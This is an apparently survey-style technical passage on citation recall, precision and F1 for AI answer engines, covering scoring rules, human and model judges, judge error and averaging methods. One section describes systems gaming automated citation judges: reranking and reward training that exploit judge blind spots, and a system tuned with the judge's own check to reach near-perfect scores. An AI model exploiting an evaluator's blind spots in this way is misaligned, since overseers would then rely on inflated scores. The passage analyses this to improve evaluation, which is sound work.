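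The case against rewarding partial support is that a citation lends credibility to the whole sentence. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch is more intelligent and can direct traffic. The best available source covers only the hub. Citing it may lead readers to trust the claim about the switch too, especially if they don't open the source, but omitting the citation makes the whole sentence look unsupported. Xu and colleagues conclude that such a sentence should never get the top rating, even with the best citation available.

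They also tested how well several automatic scores matched people's ratings of citations in 1,000 answers, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none. The correlation was 0.22 for ALCE's F1 and 0.12 for *LongCite*'s. For *LongCite*'s recall alone it was 0.53, and for its precision alone it was -0.04. The raters also considered things that citation F1 ignores, such as whether a better source was available, so low correlations are not surprising. The gap between *LongCite*'s recall and precision is more informative, because the raters and the judging model were the same for both. A precision rule that accepts any partial support seems to be a poor predictor of which answers people consider well cited.

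A more basic problem with half credit in recall is that it rewards sentences a reader can't fully check. If every sentence in an answer has one citation that supports only half of it, *LongCite* still gives the answer an F1 of 0.67. If the score is supposed to measure verifiability, recall should require full support.

A more generous rule is reasonable for precision, which measures whether a citation helps. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) combines the two rules in a benchmark for AI research reports, requiring full support for recall but accepting partial support for precision. With the transition left out, the museum answer would have a recall of 3/4, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. Motetti and colleagues avoid the question of partial support by splitting sentences into single claims. Citations 2 and 3 would then each fully support the claim about 1974, and even ALCE's test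 would credit both.

### A ranking that depends on the rule

Qian and colleagues scored the same answers under ALCE's rule and their own, with the same entailment model, so the judge can't explain the differences. These are their results on ASQA for two of the seven models they prompted with worked examples, in percent:

| Model | ALCE recall | ALCE precision | ALCE F1 | New recall | New precision | New F1 |
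|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 60.1 | 58.7 | 59.4 |

GPT-3.5 trails Mistral-7B by 5.2 points under ALCE's rules and leads it by 0.6 under the new ones. The reversal is entirely due to the new precision rule, which would have put GPT-3.5 ahead by 1.3 points if it had been the only change. Changing only the recall rule would have widened Mistral-7B's lead to 6.0 points.

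A lead of 0.6 points on 948 questions is too small to show that GPT-3.5 cites better. The more solid result is that a five-point gap disappeared even though both models' answers stayed the same. The effect also varies by dataset. On ELI5, GPT-3.5's precision almost doubled, from 24.9 to 47.2, but the order of the seven models stayed the same.

GPT-3.5 probably gained partly because it often cited overlapping passages, which ALCE penalizes and the new rule doesn't. But something else seems to differ between the two calculations. Any citation that passes ALCE's test should also pass the new one, so precision should never fall under the new rule. On a third dataset, WebGLM-QA, it did fall for several models, including Mistral-7B, which dropped from 66.4 to 62.8. Qian and colleagues don't explain this, so redundant citations may not account for all of GPT-3.5's gain.

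*LongCite* contains a similar reversal. On 50 realistic questions about long documents, its smaller model, LongCite-8B, beat LongCite-9B 67.4 to 63.6 under the paper's own scoring but lost 42.0 to 47.1 under ALCE's. Human annotators who followed *LongCite*'s rule also scored the smaller model higher, 82.6 to 75.8. Here the judge differed as well as the rule, with GPT-4o used for *LongCite*'s scoring and an entailment model for ALCE's, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

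### Whether redundant citations deserve a penalty

The argument for penalizing unnecessary citations is that they waste the reader's time. Thakur and colleagues call overcitation "often distracting and unnecessary for the user". Someone who checks statement 2 carefully may open citations 2, 3 and 4 and learn nothing from citation 3 that citation 2 hadn't already shown.

Giving credit for redundant citations also makes the score easier to inflate. Suppose the museum answer cited two more pages that each confirm the address in statement 1. With the rest of the answer unchanged, precision under the human rule would rise from 5/7 to 7/9, and F1 from 0.73 to 0.76. ALCE's F1 would rise even more, from 0.50 to 0.58, because ALCE penalizes a redundant citation only when the cited page doesn't fully support the statement by itself.

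Gao and colleagues point out, however, that human authors often cite several sources for the same point to make it more credible, and that readers may welcome this for critical claims such as medical advice. A second source also helps when the first is behind a paywall or has disappeared. It adds corroboration only if it is independent. Two websites that copied the same press release amount to one source, and none of the four rules checks for this kind of overlap.

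The annotators in Xu and colleagues' study could delete citations from an answer or add others from the retrieved passages, and had to give a reason each time. They marked 4.5% of citations for deletion as redundant. More often, in 6.7% of cases, they added a citation purely for credibility when the existing ones already covered the statement. Missing citations also lowered their ratings more than superfluous ones did. This suggests that people don't mind a little redundancy, but the models had instructions to cite at most three passages per sentence, so the study doesn't show how people would react to ten.

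Scoring rules can also err in the other direction and demand redundancy. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in a benchmark where models select quotes from a document. Its F1 score measures overlap with an official list of quotes, not support for each sentence. In 46% of the 200 questions they annotated, quotes on the list repeated one another, so a model had to cite the same fact more than once to get full recall.

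Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 systems, accepting any quote that stated the required fact and no longer requiring the repeats. Among the 65 competitive systems, 11% of pairs switched order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cited about five quotes per question, fell from 9th to 19th. A fine-tuned Qwen model, from a group that cited two or fewer, rose from 20th to 4th.

Qian and colleagues report scores for both concise and comprehensive citation, because the better option depends on the use. That is sensible when both scores are available. For a single measure of verifiability, I am inclined to think that redundant citations should not lower precision, but the evaluator should report the average number of citations per statement next to F1.

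 That keeps precision a test of whether citations help, and it exposes an engine that pads its answers with duplicates.

### What to state alongside the score

It isn't enough for a report to say that it uses citation F1 "following ALCE". *LongCite* and Qian and colleagues both start from ALCE's definitions and change them, and Gao and colleagues' own human check used a different precision rule. For another evaluator to compare a score with their own, the report needs to state:

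- what counts as a statement and as a source, and what happens to statements without citations;
- whether recall gives any credit for partial support;
- whether a partial citation counts towards precision always, never, or only when the statement has full support overall;
- whether a citation loses credit when the others are enough without it, with the exact test;
- whether the judge checked every citation or only the first few, and whether it judged them one by one or together;
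- who or what the judge was, and how the evaluator averaged the results;
- recall and precision separately, with the average number of citations per statement.

If two reports differ on any of these points, their F1 scores can't be converted into each other, because the effect of the difference depends on how often each engine produces partial and overlapping citations. Comparing the reports requires scoring both sets of answers again under one rule. This takes much less work if evaluators publish the judge's verdict on each citation alone and on each statement's citations together. Those verdicts are enough to apply the human rule, but ALCE's rule also needs a verdict on the citations that remain after each one is removed.

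## Judging whether a source supports a statement

All the scoring rules start from verdicts on whether a source supports a statement, which can come from a person, an entailment model or a language model. These judges differ in cost and in the mistakes they make, and every mistake affects the score.

### People

Liu and colleagues recruited their annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Candidates read the guidelines and judged five trial answers, and only those who did well judged the real ones. For each answer, an annotator rated the writing, unticked the sentences that needed no source, and then checked every cited page. Besides full, partial and no support, the form had options for a page that wouldn't open, a page that both supported and contradicted the statement, and a statement too garbled to judge. Annotators who found support also pasted in the shortest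 passage that supported the statement.

The audit covered about 5,450 answers. At no more than a dollar each, one round of judging cost at most about $5,500. That is affordable for a single audit, but not for a developer who wants a new score after every system change.

Most answers had only one annotator. On a sample of 250 answers with three annotators each, pairs agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement, and 82.2% of the time on whether a statement's citations together fully supported it. The latter is a yes-or-no question, so the agreement rate gives a rough idea of how often one person is wrong. Suppose each annotator is right with probability p and they make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

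p² + (1 − p)² = 0.822

This gives p ≈ 0.90, so a single annotator would be wrong about one time in ten, and even a perfect judge would match that annotator only about 90% of the time. An automatic judge's agreement with a single annotator is therefore better compared with 90% than with 100%.

Using several annotators per answer reduces the error but multiplies the cost. Xu and colleagues had four models answer 300 questions and three people annotate each of the 1,200 answers. The annotators read all ten retrieved passages and decided whether each statement came from those passages, the user's question, earlier parts of the answer or the model's own knowledge. They then rated the citations from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.980 for the origin of statements and 0.774 for the ratings.

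### Entailment models

ALCE's judge is an 11-billion-parameter entailment model called TRUE, trained on six public datasets of paired texts. Evaluators can run it on their own hardware, so they pay only for computing.

In the human check by Gao and colleagues, ALCE's verdict matched the annotators' for 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement, was 0.698 and 0.525:

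kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For recall, chance agreement works out at about 0.51, so kappa is (0.851 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.70.

ALCE flagged 82.3% of the statements that people found insufficiently supported, and people agreed with 84.2% of its flags. Combined with its overall accuracy, these figures imply that it correctly passed about 87% of the supported statements.

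Some of TRUE's mistakes come from its design. It has no verdict for partial support, and it judges each statement without the surrounding text. Xu and colleagues give the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", where the model cannot determine what "It" refers to.

Good agreement with human labels on one kind of material doesn't guarantee it on another. In *LongCite*, the researchers labeled 1,064 statements and 909 citations by hand, in 150 answers about long documents, and compared ALCE's verdicts with their own. Agreement was only 64.7% for recall and 47.4% for precision, with kappas of 0.247 and 0.146. Part of the drop occurred because the human labels followed *LongCite*'s more lenient scoring rules. Language may also have contributed, since some of the questions and documents were in Chinese and TRUE was trained on English text.

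### Language models

*LongCite* uses GPT-4o to judge support, with one request for each statement and another for each citation, so those 150 answers required 1,973 judgments. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 75.0% of recall judgments (kappa 0.544) when partial support was a separate category, and on 80.2% (kappa 0.593) when it counted as no support. It matched them on 88.8% of precision judgments (kappa 0.655).

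GPT-4o was stricter than the human judges, giving the model GLM-4 an F1 of 47.1 compared with their 60.2. The researchers attribute the difference to cited snippets often containing phrases such as "he" or "our method" that refer to something outside the snippet.

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, as the judge. The researchers also labeled 200 statements themselves, without knowing which model had written them or how long the cited chunks were. The F1 scores from their labels matched the judge's exactly for 81.0% of statements, with a kappa of 0.706. Agreement was 82.5% for recall and 80.5% for precision.

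The researchers consider the judge equally reliable at every chunk length, since exact agreement on F1 stayed between 79.7% and 82.9%. However, kappa fell from 0.78 for chunks of one or two sentences to 0.64 for chunks of 16 or 32 sentences. Each of these groups had only about 65 to 70 statements, too few to tell whether the fall is noise or the judge gets worse as the cited text gets longer.

Qwen's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-4o's on 600 statements and 0.88 with Llama-3.3-70B's on 35,926. This shows that the results don't depend on one particular model, but it is weak evidence that the verdicts are right, because language models can share the same mistakes.

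The largest comparison with people comes from TREC. Thakur and colleagues collected about 11,000 verdicts from assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. GPT-4o judged the same pairs of sentence and passage. For 22 questions, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdict and agreed with it 56% of the time. For the other 14, they saw its verdict first, and agreement rose to 72%. The questions differed between the two conditions, but some of the increase is probably due to assessors deferring to GPT-4o.

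GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors here, finding no support in 18% of the from-scratch pairs, compared with their 35%. With half credit for partial support, the pairs average 0.64 by GPT-4o's verdicts and 0.53 by the assessors'. Since the model judge in *LongCite* was strict instead, these results suggest that whether a model is biased toward leniency or strictness depends on the material and the prompt.

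GPT-4o and the assessors agreed more on how the systems ranked than on individual verdicts. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was above 0.79, meaning that they put roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. This is reassuring for ranking 45 systems of very different quality, but less helpful for choosing between two of similar quality.

The assessors weren't always right either. Another person rejudged 537 of the disagreements. For those in the from-scratch condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. One assessor found no support for the claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Assessors also sometimes accepted claims that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they knew the claims were true. GPT-4o confused police with security specialists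 and missed unsupported details at the end of sentences. It also rated passages as partial support when they only shared a theme with the statement.

This rejudging suggests that GPT-4o's verdicts are better than the 56% figure indicates, though the rejudging reflects only one person's opinion. When Llama-3.1-405B judged the same disagreements, it mostly agreed with GPT-4o. In the from-scratch condition, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Both models may be right more often than the assessors, or they may make the same mistakes.

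The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* describes a similar design for the following year, with longer questions and GPT-OSS 120B as the automatic judge. That model has open weights, so an evaluator can keep a copy and repeat the test later, whereas a commercial model may change or disappear.

Xu and colleagues built CiteEval-Auto, a language-model judge for a broader task, predicting how people rate citations. It prompts GPT-4o to work out where each statement came from, propose corrections to its citations and then rate the citations. For whole answers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with people's, compared with 0.53 for *LongCite*'s recall. The researchers fitted part of CiteEval-Auto to ratings from the same annotation project, but a version without that fitting still reached 0.65, so most of the advantage seems to come from the procedure. The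 comparison doesn't show that CiteEval-Auto is better at recognizing support, since the human ratings covered more than support.

This table collects the agreement figures for support alone. "Partial as none" means that partial support counted as no support.

| Judge and test | Recall: agreement | Recall: kappa | Precision: agreement | Precision: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator against another, Liu and colleagues | 82.2% | not given | 82.0% | not given |
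| TRUE, Gao and colleagues | 85.1% | 0.698 | 77.6% | 0.525 |
| TRUE, *LongCite* (partial as none) | 64.7% | 0.247 | 47.4% | 0.146 |
| GPT-4o, *LongCite* (partial as none for recall) | 80.2% | 0.593 | 88.8% | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* | 82.5% | 0.640 | 80.5% | 0.660 |

The rows are based on different answers and labeling rules, so they can't be used to rank the judges. Only the two *LongCite* rows share a dataset, and in them GPT-4o did much better than TRUE under the paper's own rules. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well judge better, but an evaluator who uses one needs to test it.

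### How judge error distorts the score

Suppose a judge recognizes a share a of the supported statements and wrongly passes a share b of the unsupported ones. If every statement has a citation and the true recall is R, the measured recall is:

measured R = aR + b(1 − R)

If a judge accepts 90% of supported statements (a = 0.90) and 20% of unsupported ones (b = 0.20), an engine with a true recall of 0.60 scores 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62, and one with a true recall of 0.90 scores 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83. The real gap of 30 points shrinks to 21 because the judge's errors multiply every difference by a − b, which is 0.70 here. The measured score is too high when true recall is below 0.67 and too low when it is above. Scoring more answers doesn't remove this bias.

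In a validation study on a sample where 60% of statements have full support, this judge would agree with the correct labels 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Those figures are about as good as the best in the table.

The same calculation works for real judges, if full support is the only pass and the human labels are correct:

| Judge | Supported statements recognized (a) | Unsupported statements passed (b) | A 30-point gap becomes |
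|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 20% | 21 points |
| TRUE, in Gao and colleagues' check | 87% | 18% | 21 points |
| GPT-4o, against TREC's from-scratch verdicts | 74% | 27% | 14 points |

The last row is pessimistic, because the assessors made some of the mistakes that it blames on GPT-4o.

The formula also assumes that a and b are the same for every engine, which may not be true. In Gao and colleagues' human check on ASQA, ChatGPT led Vicuna-13B by 23.1 points of recall according to people and by 25.0 according to ALCE, so the gap didn't shrink. Different error rates can also give engines with the same true recall different scores. Suppose two engines both have a true recall of 0.60, but one paraphrases so smoothly that the judge passes 40% of its unsupported statements instead of 20%. The smoother engine would score 0.70 and the other 0.62.

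Uncited statements are another reason error rates differ. They fail automatically, so the judge can't pass them by mistake. For example, one engine might cite a source for every statement, with 60% of the citations supporting the statement, while another cites sources for only 60% of its statements, with every citation supporting the statement. Both have a true recall of 0.60, but with the judge from the earlier example, the first scores 0.62 and the second 0.54. The first engine scores higher because the judge mistakenly accepts some of its bad citations, while the second engine leaves the statements it can't support uncited.

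Under ALCE's rule, an error in judging recall also affects precision. If the judge wrongly marks a statement with three good citations as unsupported, the answer loses credit for one statement in recall and three citations in precision, which lowers F1.

### Systems tuned to the judge

These calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to how the system was developed. That assumption fails when a developer uses the same judge to choose or train the system being scored.

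Gao and colleagues tested a mild form of this. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. Then they had people check the results:

| Dataset and measure | One answer | Best of four | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, recall by ALCE | 75.3 | 83.9 | 8.6 |
| ASQA, recall by people | 74.7 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| ELI5, recall by ALCE | 52.8 | 63.0 | 10.2 |
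| ELI5, recall by people | 50.8 | 59.7 | 8.9 |

Reranking improved the citations on both datasets, but on ASQA human raters found only about half of the improvement that ALCE's scores showed. Before reranking, the human and ALCE scores had differed by less than a point. On ELI5, the raters found nearly all of the improvement. The human check used a small sample, so the exact shares are uncertain.

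Picking the draft with the highest score favors answers with better citations, but it also favors answers that the judge overrates, so some inflation of the score is inevitable. Suppose no passage supports a certain claim and the judge accepts 20% of such claims as supported. If the four drafts word the claim differently and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one version is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

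Training on citation scores, as in *DR Tulu* and *DEEPRUBRIC*, applies the same pressure many more times. The model writes an answer, the judge scores its citations, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can raise its score by citing better sources or by making statements that the judge wrongly passes, and the reward is the same for both. If the judge tends to overlook the ends of sentences, as GPT-4o did at TREC, the model could learn to put unsupported details there.

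Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Insider Knowledge* that a system can get near-perfect scores from an automatic judge when its developers know or can guess parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompts. They built a report-writing system called Crucible and tested it with AutoArgue, which uses a language model to check whether each citation supports its sentence. One version of Crucible ran AutoArgue's own check on every sentence before including it and discarded those that failed.

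This attack was deliberate, so it shows that gaming is possible, not that trained models do it. Filtering out sentences with bad citations helps readers, but the score then mostly measures whether the judge's decisions are consistent. Xu and colleagues' automatic editing experiment has the same weakness. CiteEval-Auto both proposed corrections to citations and rated the corrected answers. Its ratings rose for every model, but people didn't rate the corrected answers.

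Dietz and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on a judge of search relevance. The judge's creators used its labels to reorder search results, and people agreed that the results had improved. But the judge became worse at ranking systems. Its rank agreement with people fell from 0.89 to 0.63 once systems contained the judge, and to 0.38 among the top ten systems, which are the ones people most want to compare.

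Dietz and colleagues suggest defenses such as combining several prompts and judging with a model that developers had no access to. A different model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as may have happened with Llama and GPT-4o at TREC. The safest check is to have people label a sample of the tuned system's answers.

### Validating a judge on a hand-labeled sample

An evaluator can estimate a judge's error rates with a few hundred labels per engine:

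1. **Sample the answers that the score will cover.** Published agreement figures come from other answers and sources. Draw statements at random from each engine, using the same questions for all of them. About 100 supported and 100 unsupported statements with citations give a margin of error of roughly 6 points for a (if it is near 90%) and 8 points for b (if it is near 20%).
2. **Have two people label each statement independently.** Hide the engine's name and the judge's verdict, since people tend to defer to a verdict they have seen. Show them the question, the whole answer and the same source text that the judge gets. They should apply the definitions of support that the score uses, and copy out the passage that justifies each positive verdict.
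3. **Measure how often the two people agree, then settle their disagreements.** A third person can decide the disputed cases. If the first two often disagree, the instructions are probably unclear, and no judge can do well against those labels.
4. **Calculate a and b separately for each engine.** Suppose the labelers find support for 120 of 200 statements, and the judge passes 108 of those and 16 of the other 80. Then a is 108/120 = 0.90 and b is 16/80 = 0.20. A single agreement figure would hide whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. Do the same for individual citations, because precision has its own errors.
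5. **Correct the measured recall.** For an engine that cites a source for every statement, the estimate is (measured R − b) / (a − b). A measured recall of 0.62 becomes (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60. If only a share C of the statements have citations, subtract b × C instead of b. The correction also magnifies random error, by a factor of about 1.4 here, so a small lead may no longer mean anything.
6. **Calculate F1 from the human labels as well.** If people and the judge rank the engines differently on the sample, don't publish the automatic ranking without labeling more answers.
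7. **Repeat the test when something changes.** A new judge, prompt, language or source length calls for new labels. So does any system that a developer has tuned with the judge, and that sample has to come from answers written after the tuning.

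## Combining the two rates and averaging over answers

After the judge has finished, each answer has a recall and a precision. To get one score for the whole system, an evaluator combines the two rates and averages over answers. The evaluator can do these two steps in either order, and the order alone can change the score by several points.

### Why a harmonic mean

The harmonic mean of P and R is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Small numbers have large reciprocals, which is why F1 stays close to the lower rate. If recall is the lower rate, the formula can be written like this:

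F1 = 2R × P / (P + R)

The fraction P / (P + R) is then at least 1/2 and less than 1, so F1 lies between R and 2R. With a recall of 0.10 and a precision of 0.90, F1 is 0.18, while the arithmetic mean is 0.50. The YouChat engine came close to this case in the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, with a recall of 11.1% and a precision of 63.6%. Its F1 was 18.9%, while the arithmetic mean was about 37%.

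F1 comes from research on search systems. Van Rijsbergen's *Information Retrieval* (1979) defines a single number, E, for how badly a set of retrieved documents matches the set of relevant ones. E is the number of documents that belong to only one of the two sets, divided by the sum of the sets' sizes. Suppose 10 documents are relevant, and a system retrieves 8, of which 6 are relevant. Four relevant documents are missing and two retrieved ones are irrelevant, so E is (4 + 2)/(10 + 8), or 0.33. Precision is 6/8 and recall is 6/10, so their harmonic mean is 0.67, which equals 1 − E, as it does for any two sets.

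Van Rijsbergen also argued from what users want. Someone might give up a point of precision for a point of recall, but be unwilling to make the same trade again. The harmonic mean behaves this way, whereas an arithmetic mean always trades the two rates in the same ratio. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, reply that the geometric mean, √(PR), also has this property. It would give 0.30 for rates of 0.90 and 0.10. The choice of the harmonic mean is therefore partly a convention. The letter F also seems to be an accident. Christen and colleagues quote a recollection that the organizers of a 1992 conference took it from a different function in van Rijsbergen's book.

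### What beta = 1 assumes

Van Rijsbergen's measure has a parameter, β, for users who care more about one rate than the other. In its modern form the weighted score is:

F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. With a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.10, the score is 0.12 at β = 2 and 0.35 at β = 0.5. As β grows the score approaches recall, and as β shrinks towards zero it approaches precision.

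β is the ratio R/P at which a small gain in either rate raises the score equally, though people often describe it more loosely as how many times more important recall is than precision. (The book prints this ratio as P/R, but differentiating its own formula gives R/P.) At β = 2, an extra point of recall raises the score more than an extra point of precision until recall is twice as high as precision. At β = 1, a small gain in recall raises the score (P/R)² times as much as an equal gain in precision. That factor is 1 when the rates are equal and about 33 for YouChat.

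Even with β set to 1, an unsupported statement and a bad citation can lower F1 by different amounts. In an answer with S statements and N citations, each statement is worth 1/S of recall and each citation 1/N of precision. When the two rates are equal, an unsupported statement therefore lowers F1 by about N/S times as much as a bad citation, where N/S is the average number of citations per statement. Suppose an answer has 10 statements and 30 citations, all of them good. If one statement had no citation and the other nine kept all 30, F1 would fall from 1 to 0.95. If instead one citation were useless but its statement still had full support from the others, F1 would fall to 0.98.

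An evaluator can choose β by deciding how bad one error is relative to the other. If an unsupported statement is as bad as k bad citations, β² should be k × S/N. With k = 3 and 1.5 citations per statement, β is √2, or about 1.4. The evaluator should use one value of β for all engines, since they differ in citations per statement and changing β can change their ranking. There is a case for making k fairly large when measuring verifiability, because a useless citation beside a good one wastes a click, while an unsupported statement leaves the reader with nothing to check it against.

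### Objections to the F-measure

The F-measure has had critics for decades. Powers (2015) may be the harshest, calling it "based on a mistake" and unsuitable in most contexts in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*. Most of this criticism concerns classifiers, which sort items into classes, and some objections matter less than others for citations.

Hand and Christen (2018), in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, studied programs that decide whether two database records refer to the same person or thing. They rewrote F1 as a weighted arithmetic mean:

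F1 = pR + (1 − p)P, where p = P / (P + R)

The weight on recall, p, depends on the system being scored. In the 2023 audit, it was 0.60 for Bing Chat, which had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 58.7%, and 0.85 for YouChat. Hand and Christen object that the importance of recall should depend on the problem and the user, not on the system. Christen and colleagues compare using a different weight for each system to measuring with an elastic ruler.

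Hand and Christen propose adjusting each program until all of them predict the same number of matches. This gives every program the same weights, because the ratio of the weights is P/R, which in record linkage equals the number of true matches divided by the number of predicted ones. The remedy doesn't work for answer engines, because an evaluator usually can't adjust a commercial engine. Even if every engine produced the same number of statements and citations, that wouldn't equalize the weights, because P/R also depends on how many of each pass.

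Christen and colleagues suggest another remedy, an arithmetic mean with fixed weights, by default one half each. This is consistent, but it would again give a score of 0.50 to an answer with a recall of 0.10. The harmonic mean's shifting weights are what pull it towards the lower rate, so an evaluator can't remove them and keep the pull. For citations the pull seems worth keeping, because an engine can easily raise one rate by neglecting the other.

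F1 ignores true negatives, the items that a system correctly leaves out. This is another standard complaint about F1, but it isn't a problem for scoring citations, because there is no reason to credit an engine for the millions of pages it rightly didn't cite. Ignoring true negatives is a serious flaw when scoring a cancer test, where it matters how many healthy people the test clears.

The most important objection in practice is that F1 isn't the share of anything. Recall estimates the chance that a statement has full support, and precision estimates the chance that a citation helps, but their harmonic mean doesn't estimate any such chance. Christen and colleagues put it in the same category as a university grade point average, which is a useful summary but doesn't measure any specific quantity. An answer with full support for every statement has an F1 of only 0.5 if its precision is 1/3.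 *LongCite* reports citation F1 scores of around 0.5 for commercial models on two datasets and wrongly concludes from them that less than half of the models' statements are fully supported.

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2021), in *F∗*, offer a version that is a real proportion, at least for classifiers:

F∗ = F1 / (2 − F1)

In the example of the 10 relevant documents, F1 is 0.67. F∗ is 0.50, because 12 documents are relevant or retrieved and six of them are both. F∗ always ranks systems in the same order as F1. But citation F1 can't be converted into a proportion that can be read this way, because its two rates count different things.

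### Statements and citations are different units

In document retrieval, precision and recall share a numerator. Both count the documents that are relevant and retrieved, which is why F1 measures the overlap between two sets. In citation F1, recall counts statements and precision counts citations. If A of the S statements have full support and G of the N citations are good, the formula becomes:

F1 = 2GA / (GS + AN)

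Suppose an answer has 10 statements, 8 of them fully supported, and 20 citations, 15 of them good. F1 is 0.77, but this doesn't measure the overlap between two sets, because one rate counts statements and the other counts citations. A low F1 still shows that at least one rate is low, but the only remaining justification for using F1 here is the argument from users' preferences.

*WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) redefined recall so that it again shares a unit with precision. In this benchmark, a model reads five snippets from a Chinese search engine's results and writes a summary with citations. For each sentence, an automatic evaluator lists all the supplied documents that support it fully or partly. Precision is the share of the sentence's citations that are on this list, and recall is the share of the list that the sentence cites. If documents 1, 2 and 3 support a sentence that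 cites documents 1 and 4, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40. Both rates have the same numerator, the number of supporting documents cited, which is one here. F1 measures the overlap between the cited and supporting documents only for a single sentence, because *WebCiteS* averages each rate before combining them.

Unlike the old recall, the new one measures how completely the model cites its sources. A sentence that cites only one of four supporting documents gets a recall of 0.25, even if a reader can check the whole sentence against that document. Deng and colleagues also report the old recall, which they call the AIS score, so the two can be compared. For ChatGPT's summaries of snippets, the old recall was 75.1% and the new one 64.8%. When ChatGPT instead received full web pages, cut into about 11 passages of up to 512 characters, the old recall fell to 72.2% and the new one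 to 53.6%. A likely reason for the larger drop is that more passages supported each sentence and the model cited only some of them.

The method also needs a closed set of documents, because an evaluator can list every supporting snippet out of five but not every supporting page on the web. With a closed set, the evaluator can also test whether any supplied document supports a sentence, cited or not. For GPT-4, the citations fully supported 75.7% of sentences and the supplied documents fully supported 81.1%, so for roughly 5% of sentences GPT-4 had the support available but cited the wrong document or none.

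*Towards Verifiable Generation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gets a true overlap in another way. Its models cite facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked entities, and each question comes with the smallest set of facts needed to answer it, 6.8 on average. Precision is the share of cited facts that belong to this set, and recall is the share of the set that the answer cites. F1 then has its textbook meaning, but it doesn't depend on whether a fact supports the sentence it is attached to, which the benchmark scores separately.

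The original recall is still the better choice for verifiability, because a reader needs enough evidence for each statement, not all the available evidence. However, the F1 computed from it doesn't describe an overlap.

### Three ways to average

There are three common ways to get from individual answers to a score for a system:

- **Averaged F1:** calculate F1 for each answer, then take the mean.
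- **F1 of averages:** take the mean recall and the mean precision over answers, then combine them.
- **Pooled F1:** add up the statements and citations from all the answers, then calculate each rate once and combine them.

Suppose a system gives just two answers. The short one has two statements, each with one good citation. The long one has 18 statements and six citations. Only three of those citations are good, and each fully supports a different statement.

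| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| Long answer | 3/18 | 3/6 | 0.25 |
| Averaged F1 | | | 0.63 |
| F1 of averages | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Pooled F1 | 5/20 | 5/8 | 0.36 |

Pooling gives the long answer nine times as much influence on recall as the short one. This weighting is right for measuring how likely a randomly chosen statement is to have support, but wrong for measuring how well a typical answer is supported.

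Liu and colleagues seem to have pooled the statements from all answers rather than averaging over answers. Their results for 12 types of question imply that, if each question had counted equally, overall recall would have been 60.2% for Bing Chat and 70.2% for Perplexity. The published figures are 58.7% and 68.7%. Pooling would lower the totals in this way because recall was lower on essay and debate questions, which probably got longer answers with more statements.

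Of the other two methods, averaged F1 is never higher than the F1 of averages. This is because the harmonic mean is concave, which means that its value at the average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points. Suppose one answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so averaged F1 is 0.33. Precision and recall each average 0.6, so the F1 of averages is 0.60, well above the F1 of either answer. The two methods agree only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same in every answer.

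*LongCite* calculates F1 for each answer and then averages the scores. These are some of its published results, in percent, along with the F1 of averages, which is calculated from the two rates. LongBench-Chat is a set of realistic questions about long documents.

| Model and dataset | Recall | Precision | Published F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, LongBench-Chat | 46.7 | 53.5 | 46.7 | 49.9 |
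| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 55.7 | 62.3 | 53.4 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-Large, LongBench-Chat | 19.8 | 23.9 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat, LongBench-Chat | 25.9 | 20.5 | 16.7 | 22.9 |

GPT-4o's F1 on HotpotQA is lower than both its recall and its precision because the researchers averaged the F1 scores of individual answers. The harmonic mean of the overall recall and precision would fall between the two. If a published F1 is clearly lower than 2PR / (P + R), the evaluator probably averaged F1 scores. The choice also affects the ranking in the last two rows, where Mistral-Large leads GLM-4-9B-chat by 2.3 points when F1 is averaged over answers but trails it by 1.2 when F1 is calculated from average recall and precision.

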